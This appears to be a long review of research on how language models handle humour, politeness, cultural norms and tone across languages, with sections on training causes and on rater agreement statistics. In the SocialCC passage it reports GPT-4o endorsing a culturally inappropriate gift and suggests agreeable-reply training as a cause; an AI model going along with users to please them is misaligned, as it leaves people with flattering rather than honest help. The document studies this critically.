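Appen, a company that sells data annotation, ran two studies of idioms and puns in translated marketing emails. Van Doren and Holland (2025) collected 87 evaluations in 20 languages for *Be My Cheese?*. In German, "cat's meow", an old-fashioned English term of praise, became *Katzenjammer*, a word whose sad associations make it unsuitable for an advert. In Italian, the Valentine's pun "Will you brie mine?" became an invitation to be the sender's cheese. A Swedish translation handled "feline good" better, using *spinna av glädje* ("purr with joy").

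In a larger study, also called *Be My Cheese?*, Van Doren, Ford and colleagues (2026) had five native speakers in each of 15 languages rate seven models' translations on a scale from 0 to 3. Puns averaged 1.45 and idioms 1.65, compared with 2.20 for references to holidays. The raters agreed least about puns, with a Krippendorff's alpha (an agreement measure read like kappa) of only 0.31. The source emails contained just four puns and four idioms, so one awkward example could shift an average noticeably.

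Appen has a commercial interest in showing that companies still need human raters, though few people would call "be my cheese" a good translation. The more important limitation is that the evidence comes from translation rather than dialogue, and a chatbot can avoid making puns, whereas a translator has to deal with the ones in the source text.

Automatic scoring can miss the loss of wordplay in translation. *Puns Lost in Translation* (2026), which covers English puns translated into French, found that standard measures tend to give higher scores to literal translations that lose the pun, even when the human reference translations keep it. Most of the sentence matches the references whether or not the pun survives.

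### Recognising a joke

Native speakers can mostly agree on what an idiom means, but a joke can be clear and still not be funny. The most detailed study of this outside English uses *oogiri*, a Japanese comedy game in which players answer a prompt with a punchline. In *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor*, Sakabe, Kim and colleagues (2025) took 200 prompts from two oogiri websites and had four native speakers rate each reply from 0 to 4 for funniness and five other qualities. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 then rated the same replies.

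Some of the replies were popular punchlines taken from a different prompt. People rated these 0.68 for funniness, while Claude rated them 2.18, GPT-4.1 2.41 and Gemini 3.29. The models were much better at identifying deliberately serious replies, which they rated between 1.33 and 1.40 and people rated 0.98. They seem to detect the form of a joke but not reliably whether it relates to the prompt. Across all replies, the rank correlation between human and model ratings of funniness was only 0.17 to 0.27.

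*Cards Against LLMs* (2026) found a similar divergence when models chose the funniest card in each round of a game. They matched people's choice in only 13 to 18% of rounds, while pairs of models agreed with each other in 21 to 45%. People often disagree about the funniest card too, so this doesn't prove that the models failed to understand the jokes. But if models share preferences that people don't, asking several models instead of one won't help much in predicting what people will find funny.

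In conversation, a model also has to recognise when the user is joking. The Xia study's Cantonese pun scenario requires this, but it has no separate published score.

### Replying in kind

Sakabe and colleagues also had the three models write oogiri replies. The Japanese raters placed these replies between the least popular human replies and the middling ones. Sakabe and colleagues call one of the rated qualities "empathy", but they asked the raters how relatable a reply was.

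| Reply | Relatable (0 to 4) | Funny (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Human, most votes | 2.62 | 2.56 |
| Human, average votes | 2.10 | 1.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.05 | 1.80 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.86 | 1.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.83 | 1.50 |
| Human, fewest votes | 1.51 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4.1, deliberately serious | 2.02 | 0.98 |

In one prompt, the player has to tear up a coupon and say one line. The most popular human answer was "A funeral director shouldn't say things like, 'See you next time!'" GPT-4.1's answer was a question about whether tearing it up meant zero calories. The human line scored 3.00 for relatability and 2.00 for funniness, compared with 1.25 and 0.75 for the model's.

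Sakabe and colleagues conclude that the models' main weakness is a lack of empathy. Of the five qualities other than funniness, relatability does show the largest gap between the models and the most popular human replies. But Gemini scored only 0.05 points below the average human reply on relatability. The most popular replies had beaten at least nine others on their website, and often a hundred or more, while each model got a single attempt. The study shows that these models were less funny than the winners of a joke contest, and that Gemini came close to an ordinary contestant. Relatability also isn't enough to make a reply funny, since GPT-4.1's serious replies were almost as relatable as Gemini's jokes.

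Riddles test a related skill. Le, Ziti and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Originality Filtering*, made models try again whenever a riddle was too similar to existing ones. Native or proficient speakers rated the results from 1 to 5 in five languages. In Arabic, models without extra training averaged 4.92 with this method and 2.71 with a plain request. The paper says that its method scored highest in every language, but in its results for a specially trained GPT-4o, the method came fourth of five in Japanese, with 3.43. The ratings cover fluency, novelty, cultural fit and whether the riddle can be solved, so the average doesn't show whether poor cultural fit caused the low Japanese score.

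In MWAHAHA, a 2026 contest for joke-writing systems in English, Spanish and Chinese, people chose between pairs of jokes, and the organisers turned the results into Elo ratings, as in chess. *RAGthoven at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026) describes a system that plans a joke, drafts several versions, criticises them and picks one. The system had the highest rating in Spanish, 1182, compared with 1140 for the organisers' baseline, Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the usual chess scale, that lead corresponds to winning about 56% of direct comparisons. The baseline was slightly ahead in English and Chinese, and the organisers counted the two as tied in all three languages.

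A rival team's system scored 1081 in Chinese, with a 95% confidence interval of 1031 to 1127, which includes the scores of both RAGthoven and the baseline. The team's paper, *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026), argues that models can now easily produce a varied set of jokes, and that the hard part is picking the one a given audience will like.

Even a very good pun may irritate someone asking a bank's assistant about a missing card, because unlike the audience at a humour contest, they have not come for jokes.

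### When a joke is unwelcome

Whether a joke is acceptable depends partly on who tells it to whom. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) had people and models rate how acceptable jokes were on a five-point scale. Jokes told by a privileged speaker to a marginalised listener scored lower, by 0.78 points among people, 0.70 for Llama and 1.16 for GPT-4o. A chatbot that marked such jokes down more than people do, as GPT-4o did, might be stiff with users who enjoy teasing.

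The study compares social identities rather than languages, and covers little about the occasions on which people joke. None of the humour studies here had native speakers of different languages judge a joke made after bad news. Suppose the student in Ibadan reads her rejection and types *akan ni* ("it's crab") with a laughing emoji. Because she joked first, a solemn paragraph of condolence would probably feel heavy. A joke in return could feel companionable, or as if the assistant found her rejection funny, and two Yoruba speakers might well disagree about how it comes across.

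## Why models write fluently and still misjudge the situation

A language model learns a language by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text. Nearly every Japanese sentence in that text contains evidence about particles and verb endings, but few show who may say the thank-you *go-kurō-sama* to whom. A novel can show that a foreman is thanking an apprentice, but a thank-you on a web page usually appears without anyone's age or rank. The same information is missing when people use the model, because someone asking a bank about a card rarely mentions their age.

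Researchers have proposed several more specific causes of tone-deaf replies. They have tested two of these in controlled experiments, training on translated replies and training on generic preference data. The experiments measured fluency and cultural knowledge, but not whether a reply suited a relationship.

### English and formal writing

Only 8% of the training text for Meta's Llama 3.1 was in languages other than English. Guo, Conia and colleagues (2024) looked for the effects of this imbalance in *Do Large Language Models Have an English "Accent"?* They had six open models describe 3,722 Wikipedia topics in English, Chinese and French, then compared the results with human writing. Llama 3.1's Chinese sentences were closer in structure to human English than to native Chinese. In samples of 40,000 word sequences, the pattern in "he was named" occurred 175 times in native English, 10 times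 in native Chinese and 56 times in Llama's Chinese.

Researchers have measured the accent but can only guess at its cause, because the developers haven't published the exact make-up of their training data. The share of English in that data can't fully explain it. The two Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had presumably learned from more Chinese text, yet their Chinese sentence structures were the least natural of all. Guo, Conia and colleagues suspect that Qwen learned too much from text written by other models.

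Readers are also unlikely to mark down a single reply for this kind of accent. The researchers tried to collect human ratings of naturalness, but annotators found naturalness hard to judge from individual texts. The pattern shows up only across a large collection of texts.

Another version of this argument is that people seldom write down what everyone around them already knows. In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) collected questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture and asked native speakers whether they knew the answers without looking them up. They also searched Google for each question, had GPT-4o grade the top ten pages from 1 to 10, and kept the best grade. The table compares social norms with what they call "literacy" (language, proverbs and slang).

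| Culture | Norms: locals who knew | Norms: best web page | Norms: GPT-4o | Literacy: locals who knew | Literacy: best web page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 96% | 2.69 | 8.72 | 56% | 6.53 |
| Arab | 100% | 2.31 | 8.80 | 20% | 7.19 |
| Japanese | 87% | 2.63 | 7.73 | 23% | 2.97 |

In Chinese and Arabic, the web covers proverbs fairly well but everyday social norms badly. English searches found better pages about norms than searches in the local language did, probably because foreigners are the ones who need to ask. This gap doesn't explain much about why strong models misjudge situations, though. GPT-4o answered the questions about norms well, so it must have learned the answers somewhere, and ten search results represent a model's training data poorly.

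Extra training on text in the relevant language may matter more for weak models. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 2.47 on Japanese norms, and a version with extra training on Japanese text scored 5.47, which is evidence that the training text matters for knowledge of norms. But extra Persian text did not improve Dorna's handling of *taarof*, perhaps because TaarofBench requires a model to act on a custom rather than answer a question about it.

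There is less evidence for the claim about formal writing. It is plausible, since encyclopaedias, news and official documents are public and most messages between friends are not. Some of the faults described earlier are consistent with it, such as GPT-4's over-formality in the Xia study and the drift into Standard Arabic in answers about Saudi idioms. However, preference training could produce the same faults, and none of these studies tested the claim by varying the share of formal text in the training data.

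### Replies shaped like translations

The clearest examples of translated style come from *DialogPII* (Roller, Czehmann and colleagues, 2026), a dataset built to train software to find personal information in transcripts. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 147 English dialogues, including emergency calls, therapy sessions and insurance enquiries. People edited them, and the model then translated them into ten languages and adapted the setting, so that a conversation in London might move to Berlin or Milan.

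Annotators gave the translations average scores of 4.3 for fluency and 4.5 for grammar and spelling, on a scale from 1 to 5. But they often commented that the dialogues followed the English too closely, especially in Turkish, Finnish, Polish and Arabic. Dialogues in several languages were too formal or inconsistent in register, and some in German, Spanish and French switched between formal and informal pronouns.

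Part of the complaint is about fluency. Annotators found expressions that native speakers would rarely use, so the score of 4.3 seems too high. The pronouns are a matter of appropriateness, but Roller and colleagues don't report how often they were wrong. These were also translations from a language with only one word for "you". A chatbot answering a German question directly may do better because it can copy the user's pronoun.

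Translation can still affect direct replies through training. Developers working on smaller languages often have no native example replies to train on, so they machine-translate English ones. In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) tested this effect in Norwegian by training two versions of the same model on the same prompts. One version learned to imitate machine-translated replies. The other wrote its own replies, another model graded them, and training reinforced the better ones, so this version never learned from a translated reply.

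Five native speakers then compared the two versions' fluency on 100 prompts. They judged the version without translations more fluent in roughly half of the comparisons and less fluent in about one in six, and called about a third ties. Its win rate was 67.5%, counting each tie as half a win.

That comparison changed the training method as well as the replies, but a smaller test held the method constant. Both models were first trained briefly on 1,000 examples of chat, then learned from their own graded replies. The final model scored 94.2 for fluency on an automatic measure when the examples were in English and 91.0 when they were in machine-translated Norwegian, so even a small amount of translated text affected the final model's fluency.

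There is good evidence that translated training replies reduce fluency. They may also spoil tone, but that is conjecture, and Norwegian is a poor language for testing it because its speakers have almost stopped using the formal "you". A model trained on thousands of replies translated into German, each with its own choice of *du* or *Sie*, might well use the two inconsistently.

One example from the accent study shows how translated style can affect register. Guo, Conia and colleagues trained models to prefer original Chinese texts over versions translated into English and back. Before this training, Llama 3.1 ended a composition about a school ping-pong contest with a literal equivalent of "the winner was announced". The sentence is grammatical, but its English-style passive sounds overly formal in Chinese, which doesn't suit a child's story. After the training, the model wrote that whoever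 was fastest had won.

*Lost in Literalism* (2025) found substantial translationese, meaning unnatural phrasing carried over from the source language, in over 40% of GPT-4's translations. It suggests that supervised training pushed the model towards literal wording, since the model had already learned from plenty of natural text. GPT-4 is an old model, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones.

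### One careful tone

In the last stage of training, developers usually have people or other models compare replies, then train the model to produce more of the preferred kind. If the preferred replies are usually thorough, careful and kind, a model may adopt that manner everywhere, even when replying to a friend's joke. Zhao and Hawkins's raters mostly preferred the models' feedback to people's, which shows how one-off choices could reward such a style.

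*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that models' default replies are so alike that preference training struggles to learn people's differing tastes from them, which means this problem could sustain itself. If every candidate answer to the student in Ibadan is a formal paragraph, her choice can't teach the model that she wanted *Eja ni o!* The paper proposes generating deliberately varied candidates, which made differing preferences easier to learn. This supports the general mechanism, though the paper didn't test politeness.

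Preferences from native speakers should help if generic preferences are part of the problem. For the *CARE* study, native speakers rated, from 1 to 10, how well nine models' replies to cultural questions fitted local expectations. *CARE* then trained four small models to favour the best reply to each question over the worst, and compared this with training on three general preference collections, two translated from English and one, HelpSteer3, annotated by people. The table shows the scores for Chinese culture, where the four collections were of broadly similar size.

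| Model | No extra training | UltraFeedback (translated) | OpenOrca (translated) | HelpSteer3 | *CARE* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.49 | 6.38 | 6.26 | 6.13 | 6.90 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.29 | 7.55 | 7.43 | 7.00 | 7.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.78 | 4.16 | 3.26 | 3.28 | 4.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.53 | 3.31 | 3.48 | 3.69 | 3.61 |

The general collections lowered the score in 8 of 12 cases, while the native cultural ratings raised it for all four models. Mistral gained very little, and Guo, Naous and colleagues conclude that a model needs some basic cultural knowledge before preferences can help it.

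The native ratings had an advantage because the test questions came from the same collection as the training questions, but the trained models also improved on most of the outside tests of cultural knowledge. More importantly for tone, GPT-4o assigned these scores by comparing each answer with a human reference answer. The scores measure how well the model answered a question about a culture, and a stiff answer could still get a 9.

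*MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring tone. Native speakers of 47 language varieties rated replies from 1 to 5. The average was 4.01 for fluency and 3.89 for "localized tone", which covers local expressions and cultural sensitivity. The gap is small and the prompts differed for each quality, so these averages are weak evidence that models handle tone worse than fluency.

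The researchers then trained a judge model on these ratings and used it to train a small chat model. When native speakers of ten languages compared the chat model's replies from before and after this training, they preferred the new replies 55.7% of the time and the old ones 35.2%. The average rating rose from 3.31 to 3.67. This is the best evidence here that changing the reward used in training can improve tone, though the ratings combine tone with fluency.

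Rewarding local style can also go too far. An automated judge put the improvement at 0.86 points, while the human raters put it at 0.36. Whitehouse and colleagues suspect that such judges favour a "stylistic caricature" of native speech. A model trained long enough against such a judge might overuse proverbs.

### What the user leaves out

A chat prompt rarely states the user's age, status or region, and its language narrows down the region only slightly. *Location Not Found* (2026), a test of what models assume when a user's location is unstated, covers 49 locales across 12 languages. Its questions are about matters such as mains voltage and tax dates, but manners also vary between countries that share a language.

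Missing information clearly affects factual answers. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models answered cultural questions better in English with the culture stated than in the local language without it. Adding a single word associated with the culture to the local-language question closed much of the gap. TaarofBench found nearly the opposite for manners. Models did much better in Persian than in English, and naming Iran in an English prompt hardly helped. Naming a country may be enough for a model to recall facts about it, but not how people there talk.

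More context doesn't remove every problem. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) rewrote vague Korean questions about images to make them explicit. Of the errors that remained, 19.0% were factual errors caused by gaps in cultural knowledge, and only 1.2% came from language. For example, models said that orange sandbags left by a rural road for winter snow were wasp traps.

The evidence is mixed on whether models misjudge age and status because they lack information about them. In the Japanese business emails, describing the audience made the model switch from first names to family names. But in the Javanese test, the prompt gave both speakers' roles, and the models still did only about as well as a model that always used the informal level. If missing information were the main cause, stating the roles should have helped much more.

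*LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) tested how models use clues about a user's background. Its conversations had six levels of clues, from none to "I am from" followed by a country. Some of its questions have a clear local answer, such as whether to give a temperature as 104 °F or 40 °C. The paper reports that the models could infer the background but failed to use it in their replies, so missing information does not explain that failure.

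### Knowing a custom and not using it

Wu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *SocialCC*, studied knowledge that models have but don't use, by simulating encounters between people from different countries. They wrote 3,060 scenarios covering 60 countries. In each scenario, two language models play characters. One, the instigator, is told to suggest something that breaks a custom. The other, the model being tested, is told the scene, the characters' nationalities and its own goal, but not the custom.

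The test has three steps. First, an instigator suggests something that goes against a local custom, and the tested model gets a point for awareness if it spots the problem by itself. The instigator then asks whether the suggestion might be inappropriate, and the model gets a point for knowledge if it can name the custom. Finally, the instigator proposes something that clashes with a value most people in the country hold, such as working overtime where people prize their leisure. The model's behaviour gets a score from 0 to 3.

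In one scenario, Mike wants to buy lilies for Emily, a Japanese friend who has been accepted into college. GPT-4o, playing Kim, who is also Japanese, calls the lilies a great idea and offers to add a card. When Mike then asks whether lilies are a good choice for someone from Japan, GPT-4o replies that they can be associated with funerals and suggests cherry blossoms or a bonsai. The model had this information from the start but used it only after a question linked lilies with Japan.

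The table shows the first two scores for five of the 14 models.

| Model | Noticed the problem unprompted | Named the custom when asked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 45% | 61% |
| Qwen3 32B | 37% | 50% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32% | 45% |

GPT-4o scored highest for knowledge of customs but detected fewer than half of the problems. Nine of the 14 models scored higher for knowledge than for awareness. The other five, including GPT-4.1, scored higher for awareness, which shows that a model can detect a problem without identifying the exact rule. Llama 3, for example, avoided giving chrysanthemums to a Dutch person because the flowers are linked with death in China, but failed to identify them as mourning flowers in the Netherlands too.

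Some models do show this gap, though newer ones may not. Its size depends partly on how the question is asked, because asking whether lilies suit someone from Japan strongly hints that they don't. Many people would also remember a custom only after such a hint. But chatbot users seldom give one, so the lower score, measured without a hint, is closer to what they would experience.

It is still unclear why GPT-4o agreed to the lilies. It may not have connected the flowers with the nationality in Kim's instructions, or it may have gone along with a friendly suggestion because its training rewarded agreeable replies. *SocialCC* doesn't distinguish between these explanations. A reminder to check local customs might fix the first problem, but the second would require a model that is more willing to disagree.

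The behaviour score is much harder to use because its definitions conflict. In the main text, a 1 means that the model pursued its goal and ignored the other person's norms, while a 2 means that it respected the norms and gave up the goal. The instructions to the judge reverse this, giving a 1 to a model that respects the norms but misses its goal. GPT-4o got a 1 in 50.4% of conversations, which could mean either that it ignored the norms or that it missed its goal. Only the top score has a clear meaning. GPT-4o got it in 49.3% of conversations and GPT-4.1 in 57.7%.

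GPT-4o also did the judging. It matched human labels for 88% of the awareness scores and 88% of the knowledge scores in a sample of 450 scenarios. Judging errors alone could create GPT-4o's 16-point gap only if they tended to raise one score and lower the other, which is possible but unlikely. A more serious limitation is that all the conversations are in English and between invented people. The customs come from an etiquette reference, and a real Japanese teenager might not mind the lilies.

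### When the relationship is unknown

Better training can't give a model information about who has just opened a chat window. The model can use a safe default, mirror the user's style or ask. None of the studies above had native speakers compare these three approaches, so the case for each rests mostly on the findings about politeness in earlier sections.

A safe default is a politeness level that few strangers would find rude, such as *haeyo* in Korean, *desu* and *-masu* endings in Japanese or *Sie* in German. It takes no effort from the user and suits a bank, but it can sound distant, which matters more for a companion chatbot. Some customs have no neutral option, since a reply to an Iranian's offer has to either accept or decline it.

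Chatbots that mirror a user's style are doing something people also do. Whitehouse and colleagues base their work on the linguist Allan Bell's theory of audience design, which says that speakers adapt their style to the person they are addressing. Users often welcome replies that match their dialect, message length or emoji. Copying their politeness level is riskier, because one speaker is often expected to be more polite than the other, as with the Javanese grandmother and her grandchild. An elderly Korean who types in *hae* may likewise expect *haeyo* back. People also write curtly to machines, and a learner may have used the wrong ending by accident.

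Adapting replies to a user's presumed culture is worse still. *Localized Cultural Knowledge* found that stating the culture made answers more accurate but also more stereotypical. A user with a Persian name who grew up in Toronto may not want a ritual refusal from an assistant.

Asking the user gives the most reliable answer but takes their time. The question can also be rude, as when a bank asks for a customer's age before saying where their card is. Asking makes more sense when the user wants help with a message to somebody else, because "Who is this for?" sounds natural and a mistake would embarrass the user. The assistant could also write a formal and a casual version and let the user pick, though this makes the reply longer.

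For most chats, a sensible policy is to start at the ordinary polite level, match the user's length and warmth, and drop the polite endings only if the user invites it. The assistant should ask questions only about messages to other people and customs where a wrong guess would cause real offence, and only after checking whether the prompt already contains the answer. For example, a user who asks how to apologise to *obāchan* has already said that the apology is for their grandmother.

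## How far raters agree, and what the averages can show

Only Korean speakers can judge whether a chatbot's default politeness suits Koreans, and they won't all agree. Researchers summarise how closely their raters agree in a single number, where 1 usually means perfect agreement. A score of 0.8 can mean different things in two studies, because the measures define disagreement differently and some sets of replies are much easier to agree on than others.

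### The same order, two points lower

Suppose two Japanese raters, Abe and Mori, score three replies from the bank's assistant. Abe gives them 5, 4 and 3, and Mori gives them 3, 2 and 1. They rank the replies in the same order, so their rank correlation, which compares only order, is 1. But Abe finds the worst reply passable, while Mori thinks the bank should never send it.

Krippendorff's alpha takes that difference into account:

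α = 1 − D<sub>o</sub> / D<sub>e</sub>

D<sub>o</sub> is the observed disagreement, or how far apart the scores for the same reply are. D<sub>e</sub> is the disagreement expected after randomly shuffling all the scores among the replies. An alpha of 1 means the raters always agreed on the score for each reply, and 0 means they agreed no better than shuffled scores would.

For numerical scores, a common version of alpha squares the differences. Abe and Mori are two points apart on every reply, so D<sub>o</sub> is 4. D<sub>e</sub> is the average squared difference between every possible pair of the six scores (5, 4, 3, 3, 2, 1). The squared differences for the 15 pairs add up to 60, so D<sub>e</sub> is also 4, and alpha is 1 − 4/4 = 0. If Mori had scored each reply only one point lower than Abe, giving 4, 3 and 2, alpha would have been 0.55.

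Mori's harshness matters little if the aim is only to find out which of two models is better, so rank correlation is a reasonable measure for that purpose, but it's a poor one for deciding whether a reply is good enough to send. The Xia study reports a rank correlation of 0.76, which suggests that its raters put the replies in much the same order, but not that they all meant the same thing by a score of 4.

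### Why some panels agree so well

Alpha also depends on how common faults are among the replies. Suppose two raters label ten replies as appropriate or inappropriate. They agree on eight, and each rejects a different one of the remaining two. If they accept four of the eight and reject the other four, alpha is 0.62. If they accept all eight, so that they never agree on a fault, alpha is −0.06. Alpha may therefore fall as chatbots improve and faults become rarer, even if the raters are as careful as before.

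The replies in *NormGenesis* (Hong, Choi and Kim, 2025) were among the easier ones to judge. Hong, Choi and Kim used a language model to write 10,800 dialogues in English, Chinese and Korean, covering 12 categories such as apologies, condolences and compliments. A third of the dialogues follow a local norm, a third break it, and a third break it and then repair the damage. Four Korean and two Chinese graduate students rated samples on Likert scales for qualities including fluency, relevance and adherence to norms. Alpha was 0.81 for the Korean raters and 0.72 for the Chinese raters.

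Those figures are high for a judgement about manners, and Hong and colleagues treat them as evidence of reliability, but the dialogues were meant to differ sharply. On a five-point scale of social appropriateness, the Korean raters gave an average of 4.5 to dialogues that followed the norm and 1.375 to those that broke it. In one of the Korean violations, an employee keeps justifying himself and never apologises. Raters who agree that he is inappropriate might still disagree about two polite apologies that differ by one verb ending. The paper gives only one alpha for each language, so readers can't check agreement on the subtler cases.

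According to the paper, annotators rated 100 dialogues of each type, but the published human averages may rest on far fewer ratings than this implies. All 36 averages are multiples of one eighth, which would be very unlikely if each came from hundreds of ratings.

### Korean raters and two sets of prompts

*Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) reports rater agreement for six places in Asia. The benchmark tests models that can read images, and most of its questions are short. In one example, a user asks "Should I gift this?" with a picture of a clock. Encouraging the gift puts nobody in danger, but the Chinese for "giving a clock" sounds almost the same as a phrase for attending a funeral. Raters therefore judge safety and cultural appropriateness separately.

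Raters mark each reply's appropriateness as "appropriate", "inappropriate" or "unsure". Those who pick "unsure" must write a justification, which discourages them from using it to avoid a hard decision. Those who pick "inappropriate" must say which kind of norm the reply breaks and how badly, on a scale where the mildest faults cause "eye-rolls, not outrage". "Appropriate" therefore takes the least work, so tired raters may begin to favour it.

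Three people who knew the local culture judged each reply. The table shows the alphas, which cover both safety and appropriateness.

| Raters | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Bangladesh and Singapore | 0.91 to 1.00 |
| Taiwan, Pakistan and India | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| Korea, English prompts | above 0.9 |
| Korea, Korean prompts | about 0.5 |

Leaving out the "unsure" answers made little difference.

Speech levels may explain the Korean figures, because a Korean reply can use the wrong one, which gives raters more to disagree about than in English. But the raters and prompts also differed. Nine native speakers hired through a vendor, with a median age of 35, rated the replies to English prompts. Nine of the paper's co-authors, nearly all graduate students and with a median age of 27, rated the replies to Korean ones. The Korean set included honorific and casual versions of each question and some questions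 rewritten around local situations.

Parrish and colleagues cite the low Korean figure as evidence that a country is not homogeneous. The figure doesn't support this well, because the nine co-authors agreed less than the vendor's raters despite being, if anything, more alike. Perhaps they knew the project well enough to look for subtler faults. The simplest way to test this would be to have the same people rate both sets.

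The near-perfect figures are also somewhat suspect. Raters reached a kappa of only 0.65 even on LoCar's simple check for the formal polite level. If three people never differ about religion, etiquette and taboo, they probably judged very clear cases or agreed during training on how to judge them. Parrish and colleagues warn against simple comparisons between places, partly because the teams consolidated their ratings in different ways.

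### Strict raters and different yardsticks

Mori's harshness is what testing specialists call severity, a rater's general tendency to give low scores. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) shows that correlations can easily hide it. Twelve language models scored Brazilian school essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. They all correlated with human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, but the harshest and most lenient models were 219 points apart. Severity depends partly on training, at least in essay marking, since two trained people marking English essays differed by only about 1% of the scale.

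When the same people score every model, a harsh rater lowers all the scores, so the models can still be compared. Comparing languages is harder because each has different raters. The low Cantonese fluency scores in the Xia study may mean that every model wrote worse Cantonese than Turkish or Japanese, but three strict Cantonese raters would have produced the same pattern.

Researchers can also attribute too much disagreement to severity. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) collected 1,053 ratings of 200 conversations about which film to watch. Native speakers of English scored each conversation on 18 qualities, from accuracy to rapport. For 17 of these, one measure put the reliability of a single rater at exactly zero, which Müller and colleagues attribute to differences in severity. But their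 other estimate of single-rater reliability and alpha also count severity as error, and they range from 0.12 to 0.30 and from 0.14 to 0.28 respectively. The zeros probably come from a problem in fitting the statistical model, and the low but positive figures are more believable.

Those figures are still discouraging for anyone who wants to measure manners. Raters were least reliable on "humanness" (0.12) and among the least reliable on "rapport" (0.15), which are the closest of the 18 qualities to appropriateness. Averaging over several raters helps, by an amount that follows from the reliability r of one rater:

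R<sub>k</sub> = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

R<sub>k</sub> is the reliability of the average of k raters' scores. Reaching 0.75, a usual threshold for good reliability, takes 7 raters for accuracy (r = 0.30) and about 22 for humanness. Raters who share a culture with the speakers and judge a clearly described relationship might agree more than strangers reading film chats.

Raters can also apply the same scale in different ways. In *Variations in Rating Scale Functioning In Assessing Pragmatic Performance in L2 Chinese*, Li, Taguchi and Xiao (2019) had two native speakers of Chinese rate learners' speech on one holistic scale, which combined communicative function, appropriateness and grammar. The two raters interpreted the scale differently. The scale also worked differently for different speech acts, such as requests, because its descriptions were too general to capture what matters in each. A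 chat study that uses one scale for condolences, jokes and questions about bank cards risks the same problems.

Which errors people notice depends partly on where they use the language. *Do Language Learners Recognize Pragmatic Violations?* (Bardovi-Harlig and Dörnyei, 1998) compared learners' awareness of errors in grammar and in pragmatics, the social use of language. Students learning English in Hungary treated grammatical errors as more serious than students in an English-speaking environment did, and were less aware of pragmatic errors. A likely reason is that teachers mostly correct grammar, while landlords and colleagues also react to rudeness.

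All of these people were learners, so the finding doesn't apply directly to native speakers, but it is a reason to record raters' professions. People with a background in linguistics or translation, like the Xia study's raters, may notice a misused honorific that most bank customers would miss. They may also forgive a stiff sentence because it is correct.

### When both raters are right

Some disagreements between raters would remain however much training they had, because communities contain more than one set of manners. A young woman in Taipei might find a gift of a clock funny while her grandmother is hurt by it, and both could be using the rating scale correctly. Region, dialect, religion and class can divide people in the same way. The native English speakers who rated Japanese students' requests in the earlier study were two Australians, an African American and an Asian American, who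 may not have grown up with the same idea of a polite request.

A panel can agree well because it leaves such differences out. *Pluralis* had a Malay group and a Tamil group of raters in Singapore but no Chinese group, although ethnic Chinese are the majority there. The high alphas of these two groups therefore do not show that Singaporeans in general agree. In India, the Hindi and Tamil raters were all Hindu, while the four English raters were two Muslims, a Hindu and a Catholic.

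The traditional view treats disagreement between raters as error. It assumes that each reply has a true score, that raters miss it in different directions, and that their average is closer to it than any one rater's score. This view fits disagreement that comes from careless raters, differences in severity or unclear instructions. For instance, it would be a mistake to treat the disputes caused by LoCar's vague criteria as a finding about Korean culture.

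The other view is that disagreement is part of the result. If half the raters gave the bank's *go-kurō-sama* a 5 and half gave it a 1, the bank would learn more from that split than from the average of 3. Parrish and colleagues propose that future work treat appropriateness as a distribution instead of a single correct label, though for now they settle disagreements by majority vote.

Researchers can test whether a disagreement is noise or a real difference between raters by showing them some of the same replies again a few weeks later. If a rater contradicts her earlier judgement, she is adding noise. If she repeats it and other people of her age or region share it, the difference is probably real. Clarifying the instructions is a weaker test, because disagreement could fall either because raters are less confused or because they have learned to suppress their own reactions.

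Small panels make real differences hard to see. If a reply would offend one customer in five, a panel of three customers picked at random has a 51% chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) of including nobody it would offend. With ten raters, the chance falls to 11%. So a study of how many people a reply offends needs a larger and more varied panel than a study of which model is better on average.

### Does good prose raise the score for manners?

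A halo effect would make raters agree for a bad reason. If a smooth, confident style impresses all of them, they will also score the reply high for tact, and alpha will rise.

There is some evidence that style affects the scores for other qualities. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* hypothesised that people are more inclined to believe a confident statement and that complex language makes the writer seem knowledgeable. The study varied both features in models' answers and found that assertive wording skewed how many factual errors people perceived, though this finding concerns judgements of accuracy rather than politeness.

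In Taguchi's *Analysis of appropriateness in a speech act of request in L2 English*, 59 Japanese students at two levels of English made requests in role plays, and raters scored them for appropriateness on a six-point scale. The more proficient students scored significantly higher, but the kinds of expressions they used, such as direct or indirect requests, differed only marginally from those of the weaker students. Better grammar seems to have earned them some of the extra marks. Taguchi suspects this was because the scale's descriptions included control of grammar and discourse. If so, the raters were following instructions when they rewarded good English, and a chat study would have the same problem if its definition of a 5 mentioned natural language.

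In the newest study of dialogue, by Müller and colleagues, conversations that scored high for satisfaction also scored high for trust and intention to use the system, and accuracy scores rose and fell with those for ease of use and transparency. They conclude that most of the 18 scores reflect one general impression. Some of this overlap may be justified, since people have good reason to trust a system that recommends the right films. Humanness and rapport scores were separate from the general impression, but they were also among the noisiest, and noise weakens correlations, so the separation may not mean that raters judge social qualities independently.

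Collecting each score separately reduces the problem in language models too. Sunkavalli found that it halved the halo in their essay scores.

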